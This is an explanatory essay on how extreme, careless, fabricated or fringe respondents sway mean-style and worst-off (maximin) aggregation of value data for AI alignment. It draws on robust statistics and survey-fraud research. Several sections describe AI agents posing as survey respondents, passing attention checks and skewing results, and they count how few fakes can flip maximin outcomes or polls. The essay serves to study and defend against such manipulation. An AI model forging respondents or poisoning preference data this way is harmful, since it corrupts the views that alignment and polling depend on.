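# How outliers and fringe respondents sway egalitarian aggregation of values for AI

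## How averages and worst-off rules react to one extreme answer

People disagree about how an AI system should behave, such as whether a chatbot should describe methods of suicide to a novelist or take a side on abortion. Developers and researchers who want their systems to reflect more than the views of a few employees therefore run surveys, collect ratings, hold votes on proposed rules, and pay annotators to judge model answers. The results are *value data*, and a *respondent* is anyone who supplies them, including any program that poses as a person. *Pluralistic alignment* means training AI systems to account for differences among respondents rather than assuming that they all share one underlying preference.

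An *aggregation rule* turns many answers into one result, such as a number, a rule or a trained model. A *mean-style* rule adds up or averages what respondents report, while an *egalitarian* rule depends on whoever the result serves worst. Besides their long-known ethical difference, the two differ in how far a single odd answer can move the result. Statisticians have spent sixty years building tools to measure that sensitivity.

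The most familiar use of value data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual formula sets the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The fitting step is mean-style, since every comparison adds one term to a sum and nothing in the sum records who made it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one answer, the fitted gap in score is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, and training favours that answer for everybody, including the other 30 per cent.

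### Why protect the worst off

An average can be high while some people get almost nothing. The philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gave the best-known argument against accepting this. His "difference principle" permits social and economic inequalities only where they most benefit the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* bases the principle mainly on reciprocity, because under it the better off never gain at the expense of those below them. Self-respect is another reason for the principle, since people who know their prospects are regularly sacrificed for the prosperity of a majority tend to withdraw from public life and cannot sincerely endorse the rules they live under. Rawls also adds a rule for ties, citing the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.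 The rule is to maximise the position of the worst off, then, among arrangements equal in that respect, the position of the second worst off, and so on upwards.

Rawls's difference principle does not transfer directly to a survey of individuals, because it compares representative social positions. His least advantaged are a class, for example unskilled workers. He measures how they fare by an index of "primary goods" such as income, wealth and the powers of office, so how unhappy any one member claims to be has no effect. A procedure decided by the lowest single score in a questionnaire keeps Rawls's priority for the worst off but drops the classes and the index, which kept individual eccentricity out of it. Rawls also avoided calling his principle "maximin", a name he kept for a rule of choice under great uncertainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he later accepted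 that maximin does not justify the difference principle against rivals that already guarantee basic liberties and a decent minimum, because nobody who chooses such a rival runs a grave risk.

In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cyrus Cousins (2023) recasts the argument as a game. A "Dæmon" designs a world, and an "Angel" then puts the Dæmon in the worst position in that world. The Dæmon does best by making the minimum as high as possible. Restricting the Angel's choice yields milder objectives, the mildest being the plain average. Critics object that the average gives no reason to redistribute towards the badly off and that the minimum ignores everyone else.

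Cousins describes such objectives as "robust", a word that means something different in robust statistics. The Angel picks among people whose fortunes are all real, while the adversary in robust statistics writes some of the data. Protecting against the Angel is close to the opposite of protecting against that adversary, because it relies on the lowest number in the data, which the adversary can supply.

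### Four rules and one dissenter

Let $n$ respondents give answers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ on a numerical scale, and let $t$ be the result. Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964) considers rules that choose $t$ to minimize a total penalty $\sum_i \rho(x_i - t)$. If $\rho$ is the squared distance, $t$ is the *mean*. If $\rho$ is the absolute distance, $t$ is the *median*, the middle answer when they are sorted. The related *midrange* minimizes the largest distance $\max_i |x_i - t|$ instead of a sum, so it lies halfway between the lowest and highest answers.

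Each respondent can be pictured as pulling the result toward their own answer. Under the mean, the pull grows with the answer's distance from the result. Under the median, everyone pulls equally hard at any distance, and under the midrange, only the two most extreme respondents pull at all. Huber's proposal lies between the mean and the median, with a pull that grows with distance up to a cutoff $k$ and stays constant beyond it. An infinite $k$ gives the mean, and $k=0$ gives the median.

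When each respondent scores every option, *maximin* selects the option whose lowest score is highest. If the options are points on a line and each respondent's satisfaction with a point $t$ falls with its distance $|x_i - t|$ from their own answer $x_i$, maximin selects the midrange.

Suppose 100 people answer on a scale from 0 (an assistant should never discuss some topic) to 10 (it always should). If 99 answer 7 and one answers 0, the mean is 6.93, the median is 7, and the midrange is 3.5.

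Whether 3.5 is absurd depends on the goal. At 3.5, all hundred people are equally far from what they asked for, so nobody can complain of being treated worse than anyone else. At 7, ninety-nine people get exactly what they asked for and one person is 7 points away. The total distance is 350 points at the midrange of 3.5, compared with 7 points at the median of 7.

Two fake answers, one at 0 and one at 10, distort the midrange more than a single fake does. They fix it at 5 whether everyone else says 7 or 1, even in a survey of a hundred thousand people.

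The table asks how many fakes somebody would have to add to 99 honest sevens to bring the result down to 5 or lower.

| Rule | What it makes smallest | Result with one added 0 | Fakes needed to reach 5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of squared distances | 6.93 | 40 |
| Median | Sum of distances | 7 | 99 |
| Midrange | Largest distance | 3.5 | 1 |

### Measuring the damage

Huber supplied the standard description of partly bad data, the *contamination model*. The distribution a statistician actually sees is

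$$(1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H,$$

where $F$ describes the good observations, $H$ the bad ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination share. For Huber, $F$ was a normal distribution and $H$ came from gross errors of measurement. He assumed nothing definite about $H$, and this is what makes the model useful for survey answers, where nobody knows in advance what the careless or dishonest respondents will write. The *contamination share* of value data is the fraction of respondents whose answers are careless, fabricated or dishonest.

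How much does a tiny amount of contamination matter, and where does it do most harm? The *influence function* gives the answer. The statistician Frank Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially a first derivative. Add a very small share $\varepsilon$ of answers at a point $x$, see how far the result moves, and divide by $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

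Here $T$ is the rule and $\delta_x$ stands for answers that all sit at $x$. For the mean $\mu$, the influence is $x - \mu$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. For the median of a smooth spread of answers, the influence has the same fixed size wherever $x$ lies above or below the median, so an answer of a million counts for no more than one just above the middle. For the midrange, the influence is zero for every $x$ between the lowest and highest answers already present. Outside that range it is infinite, because the midrange jumps by the same amount however small the share $\varepsilon$ of answers at $x$.

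The influence function is a derivative, so it describes only the effect of small disturbances. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he introduced the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of contaminated data that can push a result arbitrarily far, to show how far the derivative could be trusted. His rule of thumb is that linear extrapolation from the influence function is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat past half of it.

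For a finite sample, *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) counts how many of the $n$ answers an adversary must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. The count is one for both the mean and the midrange, since a single extreme answer can move either by any distance. For the median it is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor$, or about half the answers. No rule can do better if adding the same amount to every answer also adds that amount to its result. Intuitively, once more than half the answers are bad, they look like the real population and the good ones look like outliers.

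The *largest shift* is the furthest a given contamination share can move the result. It matters more in practice than the derivative or the collapse. Hampel described it in his 1968 thesis, and statisticians later called it the "bias function". For the mean on a 0–10 scale, it is the contamination share $\varepsilon$ times the distance from the honest mean to the farther end of the scale. If the honest mean is 7, a contamination share of 5 per cent can move the result by at most 0.35.

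How far fake answers can move the median depends on how the honest answers are spread. If 10 per cent of all answers are fake, the median must stay between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest answers. Those percentiles are close together when the population clusters around one value, so the median can move only a little. In a divided population they may be far apart. Suppose 51 people answer 2 and 49 answer 8. Adding three fake answers of 8, which is under 3 per cent contamination, moves the median from 2 to 8, while the mean rises only from 4.94 to 5.03. So despite its high breakdown point, the median is not steadier than the mean on every question, and it can be at its worst on the polarised questions that matter to pluralistic alignment.

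### When answers cannot run to infinity

The textbook definition of breakdown doesn't suit survey scales, because a scale that stops at 10 limits how extreme an answer can be. Davies and Gather explicitly require that results can lie infinitely far apart. Without that assumption, no amount of contamination counts as breakdown, so even a rule that copied one respondent's answer and ignored the rest would count as unbreakable.

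One fix is to transform the scale so that its ends lie infinitely far away. Davies and Gather describe this for a model whose parameter must stay between −1 and 1. They point out that the transformation puts 0.95 and 0.9999 very far apart, although a sample of 100 observations is hardly enough to distinguish them.

A more natural repair for value data is to ask for the smallest contamination share that lets an attacker move the result to a chosen value. The answer then depends heavily on the target. To drag an honest mean of 7 down to 5, an attacker needs two sevenths of all respondents, about 29 per cent, but to drag it to 0 the attacker needs all of them. Judged by the ends of the scale, the mean therefore has a breakdown point of 100 per cent, better than the median's 50, which is misleading if a shift of one point would already change how a model behaves. For the midrange with everyone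 else at 7, a single fake can choose any result from 3.5 to 8.5, but no number of fakes can push it to 9 as long as one honest 7 remains. The largest shift at each contamination share shows these differences, which a breakdown point alone hides.

With two fake respondents, the midrange is 5 for every possible honest population, so it is uninformative even though 5 looks reasonable. Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, describe the same problem in time series, where the task is to estimate how strongly each value depends on the one before it. One enormous outlier drives the usual estimate to zero, which is the centre of the permitted range but worthless as an estimate. They propose that a procedure has broken down once its result no longer conveys information about the good data. To check this, one looks at every result that different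 honest samples could produce and sees whether contamination has reduced them to a single value, as it does with the midrange. Genton and Lucas admit that their definition depends on which honest samples one regards as possible, and that contrived estimators can still get around it.

The breakdown point of a bounded quantity also tends to depend on the particular data. Hampel describes an unpublished 1978 thesis by Yves-Laurent Grize on correlation coefficients, which lie between −1 and 1. In one situation, Grize found breakdown points of 0.29 for Kendall's rank correlation and 0.21 for Spearman's. In another, both were 1. Hampel was at first disappointed that the results were not simpler, but he later came to value the thesis. He holds that the breakdown point should be a flexible tool, adapted to each problem.

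Ties can also cause problems, and they are common on whole-number scales. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven observations, five of them equal to 1.3, and measure its spread by the median distance from the median, which is known for being robust to outliers. Changing one more observation to 1.3 makes the spread zero, which statisticians count as breakdown. One respondent in eleven can therefore make such a measure useless for deciding which answers are too extreme.

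### Choosing among options

Often the aggregation selects one of several options, and no distances are involved. Suppose ninety-nine people score options A, B and C at 9, 5 and 2, and one person scores them at 0, 0 and 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of 99 people | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Score from one person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 8.91 | 4.95 | 1.99 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

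The mean picks A and maximin picks C. The dissenter scores one point higher under C than under A, while each of the other ninety-nine respondents scores seven points lower.

The breakdown point can be applied here by asking how many fake respondents an attacker needs to make a chosen option win. Among the ninety-nine alone, the lowest scores for A, B and C are 9, 5 and 2. Under maximin, a single fake can make any option win by giving it 10 and everything else 0, as long as no honest person has given that option the bottom score. Under the mean, B trails A by 4 points from each of 99 people, or 396 in total, and each fake can close at most 10 of them, so B needs 40 fakes. By the same calculation, C needs 70.

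Inflated scores can't help an option under maximin, because a new respondent can only lower an option's minimum score or leave it unchanged. If a fake respondent scores all three options at 10, no option's minimum changes, and the same is true of a thousand such fakes. A company that wanted its favourite option to win would therefore gain nothing by adding fake supporters, but would have to add fake respondents who score the alternatives very low.

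A drawback of the worst-off rule's immunity is that if the lone score of 0 for A is fake, a million more honest people who love A cannot offset it. Under the mean, doubling the sample with honest respondents halves the effect of a bad answer.

Sen and Rawls's refinement for ties compares the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal. This helps against a clumsy attack in which a fake respondent scores every option at 0, making all the minimums equal and leaving plain maximin unable to distinguish the options. With the refinement, A wins because its second-lowest score is 9, compared with 5 and 2 for the others. The refinement doesn't help if the fake respondent scores the options 0, 0 and 1, because the minimums are then not all equal.

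Compromises between the two rules can also be swayed by one extreme answer. Cousins describes a family of "power means" that runs from the average to the minimum. The geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, lies between them. It multiplies the scores together, so a single 0 makes the product 0, and in the example it also picks C. Power means closer to the average, such as the one that averages the square roots of the scores, still pick A.

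The median is hard to move partly because it does not reflect how badly the losing side fares. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) gives an example in which three managers must choose a set of strategic initiatives from a, b and c. One wants all three, one wants b and c, and one wants none. Each manager's satisfaction is the share of the three initiatives on which the decision matches that manager's wish. Choosing all three gives satisfactions of 1, 2/3 and 0. The median is 2/3, the highest any decision can reach, even though the third manager's satisfaction is 0. Choosing only b and c would raise the minimum to 1/3, the highest possible.

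### Rankings

Some value data are rankings, such as an order of importance among principles. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) extends the breakdown point to rankings. The distance between two rankings is the share of item pairs they put in opposite orders, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for exact reverses. The *Kemeny consensus* is the ranking with the smallest average distance to everyone's, a kind of median. Because no distance can exceed 1, a single breakdown point is not very informative, so the paper uses a *breakdown function*. For each distance $\delta$, this function gives the smallest contamination share that can move the consensus by at least $\delta$. It is the inverse of the function that gives the largest shift for each contamination share.

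Their results show that a median can be easy to manipulate. In an example with four items, changing less than 5 per cent of the distribution was enough to reverse half or more of the pairs in the consensus. Other notions of distance gave other medians, and none was more robust than the rest at every $\delta$. Robustness also depends heavily on how much people agree to begin with. An attacker needs to change a large share of the distribution when nearly everyone gives the same ranking, but a small change is enough to reverse the consensus completely when opinion is spread almost evenly over all rankings.

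The case closest to a fake review lies between these. If respondents split over two neighbouring items and agree on the rest, an attacker can easily decide which of the two ranks higher but can change little else. Goibert and colleagues allow ties in the result by merging items into one "bucket" when they are too close to separate. In their experiments, this made the consensus harder to attack without making it less precise.

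### Who gives extreme answers

An extreme answer can come from a careless respondent who clicks without reading and isn't trying to sway the result. Under the mean, much of the effect of such answers cancels out or pulls the result slightly towards the middle of the scale. Under the midrange, careless answers can determine the result. If twenty people each pick a whole number from 0 to 10 at random, there is about a 72 per cent chance that at least one picks 0 and at least one picks 10, which makes the midrange 5 whatever the others answer.

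A *fabricated* respondent is a fake survey participant, often run by a language model. Survey researchers can measure how often such fakes turn up. For the arithmetic, they differ from careless respondents because one operator can create many of them and coordinate their answers. Rules that shift only when a large share of answers is contaminated offer some protection, as long as each fake takes some money or effort to create. Under maximin or the midrange, the operator can move the result with one or two fakes.

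A *strategic* respondent is a real person who misreports to move the result. Suppose honest answers run from 2 to 8, so that the midrange is 5, and someone who wants 6 answers 10 instead. The midrange becomes 6. The same exaggeration does not move the median if 6 was already above it, because 10 is on the same side. However, as Goibert and colleagues recall, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that every reasonable voting rule for choosing among several options is open to manipulation.

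A *fringe* respondent is a real person whose sincere values lie far from most others'. The borrowed statistics fit this person badly, because the gross errors Huber wrote about were mistaken readings of a quantity that had a true value. A sincere 0 about what an AI system should discuss is not a mistaken reading of the other ninety-nine people's 7, so by definition it does not belong in the contamination share. It may come from a member of the minority that egalitarian rules exist to protect. Yet it lowers the mean by 0.07 and the midrange by 3.5, exactly as a forged 0 would, and no formula applied to the hundred numbers alone can tell the two apart.

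## Careless and fabricated respondents in online surveys

Survey researchers need evidence from outside the answer itself to tell a forged or careless 0 from a sincere one. One way to get it is to ask questions whose true answers they already know. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked such questions of 11,114 American adults in an *opt-in* survey, which people sign up for in return for small rewards. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eight per cent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a class with only two ships, and 6 per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. In all, 18 per cent gave a bogus answer to at least one of four such questions.

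The rate depends heavily on how a survey recruits people. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) compared six sources with more than 60,000 interviews in total. It counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, gave several answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Such respondents made up 4 to 7 per cent of the four opt-in sources, but only 1 per cent of the two panels that recruited people by drawing home addresses at random. Mercer used different criteria and a different supplier, so the gap between 7 and 18 per cent does not reliably measure change over time.

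Bogus respondents tend to say yes rather than answer purely at random. Of those whom Kennedy and colleagues flagged, 78 per cent approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84 per cent approved of Barack Obama's health care law. A survey that asks people to agree or disagree with proposed rules for an AI system would therefore overstate support for nearly all of the rules. Maximin judges each rule by its lowest score, so inflated scores cannot sway the result, but a careless 0 can.

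### Why rare views suffer most

Suppose a share $p$ of people hold some view, and a share $\varepsilon$ of respondents answer without reading and say yes with probability $q$. The share of holders that the survey records is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon q.$$

If 2 per cent of people hold a view and 4 per cent of survey respondents pick yes or no at random, attentive respondents contribute 0.96 × 2 = 1.92 per cent and random ones add another 2 per cent. The survey estimate is then 3.92 per cent, nearly double the true figure, and about half of the recorded holders answered at random. For a view that half the population holds, the same rate of random answering leaves the estimate at 50 per cent.

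| True share | Recorded if 4% answer at random | Noise among recorded holders | Recorded if 18% answer at random | Noise among recorded holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 51% | 10.6% | 85% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 17% | 17.2% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 50% | 18% |

A YouGov poll for *The Economist* made international news when one in five young Americans in it appeared to call the Holocaust a myth. A more rigorous poll with some of the same questions put the figure at 3 per cent (Undark, 2024). By the formula, bogus respondents could raise the figure from 3 to 20 per cent if they made up about 18 per cent of the young sample and always agreed, or about 36 per cent and agreed half the time.

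Bogus respondents also misreport who they are. In the study by Kennedy and colleagues, 30 per cent of bogus respondents called themselves Hispanic, compared with 10 per cent of all respondents. Since about 4 per cent of all interviews were bogus, roughly 12 per cent of interviews with self-described Hispanic respondents must have been bogus. Mercer suggests that this happens because researchers look hard for Hispanic respondents, so claiming to be one opens more paid surveys, and because the question often has a yes/no format. An egalitarian rule that favours the group with the lowest average may therefore depend on the answers of a group in which bogus respondents are three times as common as in the whole sample.

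Random answers can also hide a real grievance. If the true holders of a rare view rate an option 2 out of 10, and an equal number of random respondents grouped with them average 5, the group's recorded mean is about 3.5. A rule meant to protect the worst-off group could then fail to protect the true holders.

### A program that takes surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a fabricated respondent that avoids the impossible claims that expose careless people. The program reads a survey page and passes each question to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model receives a persona (age, sex, race, education, income, state and party) and a record of its earlier answers, so that someone who is 88 with three children does not later report driving them to football practice. A second component imitates human reading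 times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The instructions are about 500 words long and contain no guidance on particular questions.

Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time, for a total of 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. The best-known result is that the program made only ten errors in the 6,000 evaluations that used 20 standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It never claimed to have visited the moon, and it declined 97.7 per cent of the tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code. To save time, Westwood generated the answers with the language model alone, without the simulated mouse and keyboard.

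When Westwood added one instruction telling the program to favour Republicans, the Republican share of answers to a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38 to 97 per cent, while the fake respondents' stated party membership hardly changed. A pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would therefore have missed the manipulation.

Westwood then calculated how many partisan fakes would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls from the last week before the 2024 US presidential election, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 would have been enough, depending on the poll. The number is small partly because polling is fragile and partly because the polls were close. Each fake cancels one vote of the lead, so if the lead is a share $d$ of $n$ honest respondents, an attacker needs just over $dn$ fakes, which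 is a contamination share of $d/(1+d)$. In a poll of average size, 10 to 52 fakes correspond to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Against a 10-point lead, the attacker would need about 160 fakes, or 9 per cent of all answers.

Leads that small are also within sampling error, so a second sample without fakes might have put the other candidate ahead. Westwood's stricter count is more informative because it requires the fakes to reverse the lead and push the new one beyond the margin of error. That would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses, about 3 to 6 per cent of the responses.

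### Surviving inside a panel

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's identity, behaviour and devices over time, and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. A fake respondent must build a credible history before anyone invites it to the survey it is meant to distort. Westwood had already conceded that attackers would need both accounts and invitations, and that panels recruited by address are probably immune.

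Rothschild and colleagues declare an interest, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is too broad. He published the code that generates and analyses the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey platform.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick looked for unusual typing speeds and pasted text in a published audit of one platform, and presented the audit as evidence that contamination was "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues reply that the audit shows no sign of the usual measures against chatbot help, so the rate it found is probably too high, and that it does not report the questionnaire or the sampling method. Pasting is also ambiguous evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants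 tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Most of them may have been real people consulting a chatbot, and their yes/no answers could still be their own.

Odd response times have also proved to be a weak sign of bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, had suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of such times. They accept the rebuttal by Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that odd response times do not prove that bots were present, but they still think online studies are vulnerable.

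Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a larger count of machine-written responses, which Prolific funded. Fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies looked machine-written, compared with 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers blamed old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because the flagged answers were poor and chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Westwood, who declined to take part, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders cannot test its detection tool.

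The most informative estimate comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave twelve tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that few people but many agents failed. One measures typing rhythm, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that programs can read but people cannot see. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

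| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

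The Prolific rate is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people tested in person, which supports Rothschild and colleagues' view of well-managed panels. The rates further down the table support Westwood, but they don't measure only AI agents, because a person at home may paste text or look things up in ways that nobody does in front of a research assistant.

Respondents also rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, which was the survey's only question about values. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

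Zhang and colleagues doubt that many better-disguised agents went undetected. They commissioned one from a designer who knew all the tests, and it passed the four that the designer tried to beat. But it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finish in about eight, and cost $6.23 to run for a reward of $1. That loss deters anyone who cheats for money, but someone who wants to change the result could run 52 such agents for about $324, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts.

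Designers of a value survey should expect about 1 per cent of respondents to be careless or fabricated in a panel recruited by address, and between 5 and 20 per cent on an ordinary opt-in platform before screening. If honest respondents average 7 on a 0–10 scale, a 20 per cent share of such respondents could lower the mean by at most 1.4 points. With either recruitment method, a handful of them could determine the midrange, which is the average of the lowest and highest answers.

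### What screening removes

Simple attention checks catch few bogus respondents. Kennedy and colleagues asked people to choose "Silver" from a list to show they were reading, and 84 per cent of the bogus ones did so. Mercer compared three stronger methods: the trap questions, a commercial prescreening service, and a search for each respondent in a national file of registered voters. Mercer measured data quality by how sensible the written answers were, how much the order of the options swayed people, and the share of respondents who said yes to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions, which almost nobody does truthfully. That share was 7 per cent before screening. The traps cut it to 1 per cent and prescreening to 2 per cent. Both methods also improved the written answers and weakened the effect of order, though prescreening rejected nearly half the sample.

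Keeping only respondents whose names matched the voter file raised the share of yes-sayers to 12 per cent, strengthened the effect of order and left the written answers about as poor as before. About half the respondents had refused to give their name and address, and these were the better respondents, since only 3 per cent of them said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched the file, possibly somebody else's. The check therefore removed mostly honest people who valued their privacy or had not registered to vote. People with unpopular opinions have more reason to withhold their names, so on sensitive questions an identity check may exclude sincere fringe respondents disproportionately.

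Panel companies can check identity once, when a member joins, instead of in every survey. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) recommends verifying phone numbers, public records and location, and comparing answers over time. Verasight sells such a panel, which had the second-lowest failure rate of the seven platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested. Westwood notes that verifying a person at the start does not guarantee that the same person completes the survey. Harder puzzles may exclude people with less schooling or weaker English.

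Screening can move an estimate away from the truth. Mercer's unscreened sample had Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about two points. All three screening methods turned the tie into a Harris lead of 3 to 7 points. The honest respondents included too many Harris voters, and bogus respondents, who tend to claim they voted for the winner, had partly offset that error.

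### Annotators who contradict themselves

Many paid annotators, although they are identifiable people, give answers that reveal little about their values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should ask whether annotations are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, an annotator rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0.

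These are extreme cases of a common problem, inconsistent rating. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. By that measure, 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

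That figure shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of annotators, but not which verdict was right. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They found that demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter does not just remove one social group. But the filter removes permissive judgements more often than strict ones, and some of the permissive judgements it removes may be sincere.

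The consistency measure favours annotators who stay at the ends of the scale. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while ratings near the middle have room to vary, and this alone could produce part of the link between strictness and consistency. Some gaps between ratings are also justified, since by the researchers' own reading, four of the seven PluriHarms pairs contained one prompt that deserved a higher harm rating than the other. Ambivalent people may also be scored as inconsistent. Someone who rates a chatbot's neutral answer about a controversial celebrity at 87 one day and 54 another may see it first as balanced and then as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues would give such ratings less weight instead of discarding them. A fabricated respondent with a memory, like Westwood's, would probably pass a consistency filter more easily than an ambivalent person.

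## A consensus value system computed from European survey data

After screening respondents, researchers still have to combine their answers. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) proposed a method with one adjustable number, $p$, which ranges from a setting they call utilitarian to one they call egalitarian. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) extended the method from countries to individual people. Both papers use real survey data, so readers can work out whose answers determined each result.

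### What the method combines

A *value system*, as the 2022 paper defines it, starts from a list of values, such as religiosity, and a list of actions, such as divorce. For each pair of value and action, a person or country has one number from −1 to 1 for how far the action goes against the value or promotes it, and another number for refraining from the action. Two people who both prize respect can therefore disagree about whether wearing black clothes at a funeral shows it. A preference table records how strongly each value takes priority over each of the others, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning indifference.

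Let $x_{ij}$ be the number that unit $i$ (a person or a country) gives for entry $j$, and let $w_i$ be the unit's weight. The consensus consists of the numbers $t_j$ that minimise

$$U_p=\Big[\sum_i w_i\sum_j |x_{ij}-t_j|^p\Big]^{1/p}.$$

The method does this once for the judgements and once for the preferences.

The ethical labels come from *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016). At $p=1$ the formula adds up everyone's distance from the consensus, so minimising it gives the smallest total dissatisfaction, in the spirit of Bentham's utilitarianism. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest single distance counts, which fits the common reading of Rawls as prioritising the worst off. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) gives the example of a town where most people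 drive. The town would build a car park under the utilitarian setting and a bike lane for the cyclists under the egalitarian one.

The "utilitarian" label fits only if being two points away from the consensus is twice as bad as being one point away. If harm grows with the square of the distance, total harm is smallest at $p=2$ instead.

### The pull of a distant answer

Take a single entry and equal weights. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero shows that the best $t$ satisfies

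$$\sum_{x_i>t}(x_i-t)^{p-1}=\sum_{x_i<t}(t-x_i)^{p-1}.$$

Each respondent pulls the result toward their own value with a force equal to the distance between the two, raised to the power $p-1$. At $p=1$ everyone pulls equally and the result is the median, while at $p=2$ the force equals the distance and the result is the mean. As $p$ grows, the furthest respondent on each side outweighs everyone nearer, and the result approaches the midrange.

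The table returns to the 99 people who answer 7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| $p$ | Pull from 5 points away, relative to 1 point away | Result with one added 0 | Zeros needed to reach 5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 99 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.93 | 40 |
| 4 | 125 | 5.76 | 7 |
| ∞ | unlimited | 3.5 | 1 |

The "utilitarian" end of this family is therefore the most robust, and sensitivity to extremes rises with $p$. Collecting more honest answers also helps less at high $p$. A single answer of 0 among $n$ answers of 7 lowers the result by $7/(1+n^{1/(p-1)})$. With a million 7s, the drop is 0.07 at $p=4$ but 1.24 at $p=10$.

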